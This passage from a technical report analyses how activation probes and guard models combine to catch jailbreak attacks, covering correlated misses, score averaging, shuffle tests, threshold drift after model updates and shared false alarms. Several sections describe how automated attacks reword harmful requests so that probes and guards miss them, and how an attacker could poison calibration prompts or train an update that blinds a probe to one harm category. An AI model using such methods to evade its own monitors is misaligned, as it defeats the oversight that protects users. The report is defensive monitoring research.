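Now suppose that the attacks that are hard for the probe are easy for the guard, and vice versa. Each detector still misses 20% of attacks, but only 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.8%, get past both, and φ is −0.20. People hope for this pattern when they combine a probe with a guard.

Because attacks vary in difficulty, φ also depends on which attacks are in the test set. If a developer expands the original 1,000 attacks with 9,000 easy ones that both detectors catch, φ rises from 0.25 to 0.34, even though both detectors still miss the same 50 attacks.

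Mishra and colleagues used Llama Guard 3's score to predict whether a particular model would refuse a prompt, controlling for whether the prompt was harmful and for the share of other models that refused it. A one-standard-deviation increase in the guard's score still multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.9. Llama Guard has no access to the model, so both must respond to features of the prompt that the controls miss. A correlation that remains after controlling for difficulty therefore does not prove that two detectors work in the same way.

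Shared misses are just as frequent when difficulty explains the correlation. In the example with easy and difficult halves, 72 of every 1,000 attacks still get past both detectors. But the explanation changes the likely remedy, because replacing the guard with one that works differently would help only if the new guard were better at catching those difficult attacks.

### Averaging is a different rule

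The table of misses describes a system that flags an input when either detector does. It doesn't apply to a system that averages the two scores, which can miss some inputs that the first system catches and catch some that it misses.

The thresholds below are again 2.33 for each detector alone and 1.64 for the average. They give a 1% false positive rate when the standardised scores on harmless inputs are normal and independent.

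| Probe's score | Guard's score | Either one above 2.33? | Average | Average above 1.64? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.8 | no | 1.8 | yes |
| 2.6 | 0 | yes | 1.3 | no |

The average catches the first attack, which is a shared miss in the table, but misses the second, which the probe catches. The comparison slightly favours the either-one rule, because its combined false positive rate is about 2%. Raising both thresholds to 2.58 lowers that rate to 1%, and the rule still catches the second attack.

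With these thresholds, any attack that both detectors catch has an average above 2.33, so the average catches it too. The other three cells contain 250 attacks in the original example (50 that both detectors miss and 200 that only one misses). The average could catch all or none of these, depending on the exact scores, so we can conclude only from the table that it misses between 0 and 250 attacks, while the either-one rule misses exactly 50.

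Whether averaging or the either-one rule catches more attacks depends on how the scores are distributed. If each detector has a separation of 2 and the scores are also normal and independent among attacks, the average catches 69% at a false positive rate of 1%. The either-one rule catches 49% at the same rate, and one detector alone catches 37%. In the earlier example of detectors with separate blind spots, the either-one rule caught 76% of attacks and the average only 40%. A developer who plans to average the scores should measure the average's misses directly, because φ doesn't distinguish between these cases.

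### Shuffling scores within a label

Shuffling one detector's scores among inputs with the same true label lets one estimate how an ensemble would perform if its detectors' errors were independent. Shuffling the guard model's scores, for example, gives each harmful input the score of another harmful input, and each harmless input the score of another harmless one. This leaves each detector's accuracy unchanged but removes any link between their errors.

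For the original table, repeated shuffles give an average of 20 shared misses, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The real count of 50 is far higher. For the either-one rule, multiplying the two miss rates already gives the expected 20. Shuffling is more useful for score averaging, which can't be evaluated from the table of misses alone. After each shuffle, the developer recomputes the average scores, resets the threshold on the harmless inputs and counts the attacks caught.

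For the earlier pair of normal scores (separations of 2 and 1.5, correlation 0.3), the equal average catches 17.9% of attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate. Shuffling would raise this to 26.9%. The unshuffled average still catches more attacks than the better detector alone, so falling short of the shuffled result is not a reason to reject it.

Two detectors can also catch more attacks together than they would with shuffled scores. For the detectors with separate blind spots, the either-one rule catches 76% of attacks. Shuffling would reduce this to about 62%, because some attacks would then get a low score from both.

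Shuffling only among inputs of similar difficulty shows how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. In the example with easy and difficult halves, shuffling across all 1,000 attacks gives 40 shared misses on average, while shuffling within each half gives 72. The actual number is also 72, so difficulty explains all of the excess.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied a similar test to nine language models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people, and Kohli measured difficulty by how much those people disagreed. The average φ over the 36 pairs of models was 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors within three levels of difficulty, the average fell to 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles reached the observed 0.39. A majority vote of all nine models was right 72.0% of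 the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%.

Kohli's shuffles did not hold the true label fixed, but a separate simulation did. It still predicted that the majority vote would be about 94% accurate if the models' errors were independent given the label and difficulty. The measure of difficulty is a bigger weakness, because items that people agree on can still be difficult for language models. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and about half of their wrong answers on these items were "contradiction", which suggests a shared bias that human disagreement wouldn't reveal. For a probe and a guard, a developer could group attacks by how many detectors other than these two miss them.

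## New data, updated models and adaptive attackers

The correlation between two detectors' scores, and the best weight for averaging them, are measured for one pair of detectors on one set of inputs. After deployment, users bring new topics, attackers look for wordings that evade detection, and the developer eventually replaces the protected model. Any of these changes can alter how well the detectors complement each other, and can make the ensemble's threshold wrong even while both detectors still rank inputs well.

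### Failing on the same request or on the same input

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The safeguards included an 8-billion-parameter guard model and two linear probes, one on a middle layer of the protected model and one on an early layer. The other four were two simple text filters, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that takes a vote over slightly altered copies of the prompt. An automated attack searched for wordings of 100 harmful requests that would get past each safeguard and still produce a harmful reply. They ran every search three times with different random seeds.

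They separate three quantities:

- **Shared requests.** The attacker optimises a new prompt against each safeguard, and one counts how often the same harmful requests get past both. The two safeguards receive different prompts.
- **Shared inputs.** Both safeguards receive the same prompt, and one counts how often both fail on it. The formula for the share of attacks that get past both detectors needs this count.
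- **The assembled system.** The attacker works against all the safeguards running together, and one counts what gets through.

None of these can replace another. Suppose an attacker can get every request past the probe with one wording and past the guard with a second, but each detector catches the wording that gets past the other. Both detectors then fail on the same requests, but no single prompt gets past both. An attacker who faces both at once can still search for a third wording that neither catches. The combined system can also behave differently from its parts if one safeguard rewrites the prompt before the next receives it.

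Alotaibi and Ahmed's combined system blocked a prompt if any safeguard did. They did not average scores, so their results are evidence about whether a probe and a guard fail on the same prompts, but do not measure how well averaging would work.

### Two runs of the same attack

Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so two runs of the same attack tend to succeed on the same requests even without a safeguard. Across the three runs against the undefended Vicuna, pairwise φ averaged 0.620 (range 0.564 to 0.658). One could conclude that two safeguards share a weakness of their own only if their φ were clearly above this level.

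The 15 pairs without the guard had φ values between 0.488 and 0.646. The highest was 0.026 above 0.620, a small difference given that the 95% interval for a single pair was typically 0.34 wide. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average φ of these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so most of the apparent correlation between safeguards was due to differences in the difficulty of the requests.

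The guard's misses had a φ correlation of only 0.063 with the mid-layer probe's misses and 0.058 with the early-layer probe's. These low values don't show that the misses are independent, because the guard missed 3% of these attacks and the mid-layer probe missed 73%. With rates that far apart, φ can't be higher than about 0.11, even if every attack that got past the guard also got past the probe. The measured values are more than half of that maximum, so we can't tell from this study whether a guard and a probe have separate weaknesses.

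The comparison on shared inputs has a similar problem. The researchers ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts, which were the final results from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended model. The guard blocked 786 prompts, the mid-layer probe 30 and the early-layer probe none. One of the text filters also blocked none, so it and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1. This value shows only that both thresholds were too high for these prompts, and isn't evidence about how either safeguard works.

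Running the undefended model on the same prompts exposes this kind of artefact, and it exposed another on Llama-2. The mid-layer probe there blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed without it. The record of which attacks succeeded with the probe in place therefore had a correlation of 0.965 with the record for the undefended model.

When the seven safeguards were attacked as one system, they let through 2.3% of attacks on Vicuna, close to the 3% for the guard alone. Without the guard, the other six let through 57%. Only 47% of requests got past all six when each was attacked separately, so the separate tests overstated how well the six work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs as working systems, and none let through fewer attacks than its better member alone. None of the four paired a probe with the guard, the combination that matters most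 here.

### When the attack changes

On plain requests, the mid-layer probe on Vicuna separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 harmful ones. It blocked none of the 300 prompts that the attack had optimised against it. Those prompts scored on average 66 points lower than the plain requests, and the highest score among them, −10.5, was below the threshold of −5.2.

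The attack hardly needed to target the probe to achieve this. Of the 800 shared prompts, 700 came from searches against other safeguards or against none, and the probe still missed nearly all of them. The rewording that got Vicuna to comply also lowered the probe's score.

Averaging with a score this low can make the combination miss a prompt that the guard catches. In a cascade that starts with the probe, the guard would never run on that prompt. We can't tell from the published block decisions how often this would have happened, but the guard alone blocked 98% of the shared prompts, so averaging could have turned many blocked prompts into misses.

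The guard was vulnerable to a second attack, in which a language model used the protected model's replies to rewrite the request. This attack tried about 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the first.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Attacks that succeeded, first method | Attacks that succeeded, second method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Mid-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

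Alotaibi and Ahmed emphasise the rise from 3% to 19% for the guard. The guard also reduced the second attack's success by only three points compared with the undefended model, which is just as striking. That difference somewhat understates the guard's effect, because the searches against safeguards started from prompts that had already worked on the undefended model and so had more time to succeed. Even so, the second attack found wordings that the guard classified as harmless, and it needed few attempts.

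A developer who chose α using only the first attack would give the guard nearly all the weight and learn little about how the ensemble handles the second. It is safer to choose α using several kinds of attack and then test it on a different kind.

These are small models from 2023, and each attack used a single message. The automated graders also disagreed with each other on 13% to 23% of sampled replies from the first attack. That disagreement is too small to explain a difference between 74% and 3%, but is a reason not to rely on small differences between the other safeguards.

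### Thresholds and weights on unfamiliar text

A detector's threshold can fail without any attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions, then measured how often it flagged other harmless text:

| Harmless text | Mid-layer probe flags | Early-layer probe flags |
|---|---|---|
| The collection used for calibration | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Harmless counterparts of the 100 harmful requests | 26% | 7% |
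| Harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals | 15% | 1% |

The probes' scores depend partly on the kind of text. The early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts (0.643). The mid-layer probe mainly detected harm, but it also separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792.

Averaging with a guard reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose both scores are normal and uncorrelated on harmless inputs, and a new topic raises the probe's mean score by about 1.7 standard deviations, which increases its false positive rate from 1% to 26%. If the guard's scores stay the same, the equally weighted average shifts by half as much, and its false positive rate rises from 1% to about 13%.

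Even that assumes the guard is unaffected. In the study, 26% of the harmless counterparts went unanswered with the guard in place, compared with 8% when Vicuna had no safeguard, so the guard raised false alarms on this text too.

The best weight can also go out of date. If a probe has a separation of 2, a guard has a separation of 1.5 and their scores have a correlation of 0.3, the probe's best weight is 0.63. If a new kind of attack lowers the probe's separation to 0.5 and nothing else changes, its best weight falls to 0.04. The equal average, which used to beat both detectors, now has an AUROC of 0.81, below the guard's 0.86. New harmless traffic wouldn't reveal this problem, and resetting the threshold on that traffic can't fix it, so the developer needs labelled examples of the new attacks.

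### Updates to the protected model

A probe's score for a fixed text changes when the developer updates the protected model. The update changes the activations x but not the probe's weights w or bias b, so the score moves by

w · (x_new − x_old)

The guard uses only the text and its own weights, so its score for that text stays exactly the same. (If the guard judges replies, the updated model may write different ones, but then the text has changed.)

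*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measures the size of the effect for the probe alone. The researchers trained linear probes on one version of a public model, set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the next version. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. They averaged each result over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

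The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases, fell by at least half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. Yet no AUROC changed by more than 0.006. These four cases show the range:

| Update | False positive rate, multiple of old value | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
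| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Tülu 3, last training step | 0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the extra detections came with a rise in the average false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple is higher than the ratio of these two numbers because it is the average of the ratios for each split.) In the last row, the probe lost half its detections.

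AUROC does not detect these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. An update that adds 2 to every score preserves that order but pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first set of nine cases, mostly base models turned into instruction-tuned ones. The other two, and the one fall, came from the second set, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions. This may mean that routine updates do less damage, but the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets. Safety training appears to be especially disruptive. After 25 steps of fine-tuning, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with a safety dataset, compared with 1.6 times with general instructions.

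The study did not test a guard or an ensemble, but one can estimate the effect on an average score. If the whole change in the first row came from a shift in normally distributed scores, the shift was about 1.3 standard deviations. Averaging these scores equally with those of an uncorrelated guard would then limit the false positive rate to about 8%, up from 1%.

A shift in the probe's scores can do more harm in a cascade. Suppose a probe sends 5.5% of harmless traffic to the guard. If its scores rise by the same 1.3 standard deviations, it sends about 38%, and the guard costs about seven times as much to run. If the scores fell instead, the guard would cost less to run, but attacks could pass without reaching it.

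An update can also change the spread of the probe's scores. In the second set, changes in the mean and spread together predicted the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 for 90% of the 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73% for changes in the mean alone. In an ensemble, a change in spread alters the probe's effective weight. If the spread doubles and the developer keeps dividing by the old standard deviation, an α of 0.5 has the effect of an α of 0.67.

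### Repairing the scale after an update

The developer can correct much of this without new labels, by running the updated model on the stored harmless exchanges, restandardising the probe's scores and resetting the ensemble's threshold. The guard's stored scores are still valid because the texts haven't changed. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, resetting the probe's threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases of the first set.

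The stored prompts can also show whether a reset is needed. The researchers estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores on those prompts. Across the layers tested in the first set, this check detected 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly reported no such change in 90% of the others. A check based on falls in AUROC detected only 2% of the cases where the rate had changed that much.

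Neither step shows whether α is still right. The small changes in AUROC suggest that the probe's separation usually remains after an update, but the probe's correlation with a guard could change. Measuring that correlation requires running both detectors.

Attackers can target the stored prompts. If ten high-scoring harmful prompts get into a collection of 1,000, they fill the top ten places and push the threshold for a 1% false positive rate above every harmless prompt. In the experiment, the probe then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. An ensemble would have the same weakness, since the guard also gives blatantly harmful prompts high scores. This is another reason to read the highest-scoring stored prompts before each reset.

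An attacker who controls the update itself can weaken the probe more selectively. The researchers trained updates that lowered the probe's scores for only one category of harm. For one of three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten points without triggering either check. A small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category did reveal the change. The attack is also a good reason to include a guard, because such an attacker doesn't control the guard's weights.

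Updating a model can make an existing probe more useful. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with plain text, then fine-tuned the model to read five simple ciphers and kept the same probe. Its AUROC on encoded requests rose from between 0.61 and 0.64, when the model couldn't read the ciphers, to between 0.97 and 0.99 after the fine-tuning.

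That supports the idea that a probe can detect harm in an encoded request once the protected model can decode it. He and colleagues ran only probes on the encoded text, so a comparison with a guard is still missing. They report only AUROC for this test, not detection at a fixed threshold.

### A rule that neither detector applies

A probe and a guard can also lack the same information. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tests this for written rules. Each example contains a rule and a scenario, and the detector should decide whether the scenario breaks the rule. When the researchers deleted the rule from every example and refitted their activation probe, its AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.952 when the rule was present. Replacing the rule with one from a different field of regulation also gave 0.955. Deleting the scenario instead lowered the AUROC to 0.563.

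The probe had evidently learned which scenarios sound like violations, which was enough on that dataset. This shortcut doesn't work on the benchmark of crossed rules and scenarios. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to a dormant account only if its balance is below a limit. The first rule sets the limit at $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones, and the second swaps the two limits. Both scenarios involve a balance of $2,500.

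| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | compliant | violation |

A detector has to find the account type in the scenario, look up the limit for that type in the rule, and compare it with the balance.

Suppose a detector's score is the sum of a number r that depends only on the rule and a number s that depends only on the scenario. The two violations then have a total score of

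(r₁ + s₁) + (r₂ + s₂)

and the two compliant cases have a total of

(r₁ + s₂) + (r₂ + s₁)

These are equal whatever the four numbers are, so the average score is the same for violations and compliant cases. If a probe and a guard both have scores of this form, any weighted average of them does too, so neither a different α nor more validation data can help.

Combining two scores that are each at chance can help in one case. If the probe's score depended only on the rule and the guard's only on the scenario, neither would predict the label alone, but together they would determine it. A nonlinear method could recover the label from how the two scores match, but a weighted average could not. If neither score contains information about the limits in the rule, for example, no method of combining them can supply it.

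The original probe and the guards all scored near chance on this benchmark, but the guards did so for different reasons. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard use a fixed list of harms and never receive the rule. A third guard, Latent Policy Guard, takes the rule as input and correctly cited the position of the broken rule in a list of policies more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that rule with one that allowed the behaviour, the guard changed its verdict in only 7% of the cases it had flagged.

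Computation was at least part of what was missing, because the general model that did well when reasoning step by step had an AUROC of only 0.507 when it had to answer in one token. The best probe trained directly on the crossed examples used Qwen3-8B's activations and reached 0.670, so a larger model's activations do hold some of the relevant information. Even so, a developer who needs a detector to apply detailed rules would probably gain more from adding a model that reasons about those rules than from averaging two fast detectors.

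This matters more when the same question is acceptable in one context and forbidden in another than when a request is harmful under almost any policy.

### Sensitive words in harmless text

The detectors may also share false alarms. Anthropic's probe design gives the most weight in training to the highest-scoring parts of an exchange. He et al. argue that this lets a few sensitive words determine the outcome. A biologist's ordinary question can then trigger an alarm because it mentions a dangerous pathogen.

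Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows of text during training, so that one alarming phrase counts for less. It also penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges to discourage isolated spikes. Both changes helped at low false positive rates. When each probe flagged 1% of harmless exchanges, the new one caught on average about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier streaming designs.

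To test the problem directly, He and colleagues put 64 terms associated with biological weapons into innocent settings such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. They kept 448 prompts that a language model rated as clearly harmless. Every probe had a lower AUROC with these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests, though the new design still beat Anthropic's by 1.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B. Most of the probes also flagged strategy questions about a video game about spreading a disease.

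A language model that He and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier showed a similar drop on the 448 prompts. This suggests that guards can have the weakness too, although the classifier was trained for this study and is not one of the guards that developers usually download. The result also doesn't show that a guard and a probe raise the same false alarms, because two detectors can each flag 45 of the 448 prompts and have none in common.

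The seven-safeguard study gives only indirect evidence on this point. Each safeguard was tested separately, and 60 of the 100 harmless counterparts went unanswered under at least one of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that the total would have been 81 if the refusals were independent, and conclude that the safeguards tend to refuse the same prompts. But Vicuna refuses 8 of these prompts with no safeguard, and those 8 presumably count against every safeguard. Setting them aside lowers the figure for independence to about 68, so the safeguards overlap less than the original calculation suggests. The totals also cover all seven safeguards, so they don't show how much the guard and the probe overlap with each other.

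Mishra and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since probes did much better than Llama Guard 3 on instructions with alarming words. A direct test could run a standard guard and a probe on the 448 biology prompts, with both thresholds set on the same ordinary traffic, and count the prompts that both flag.
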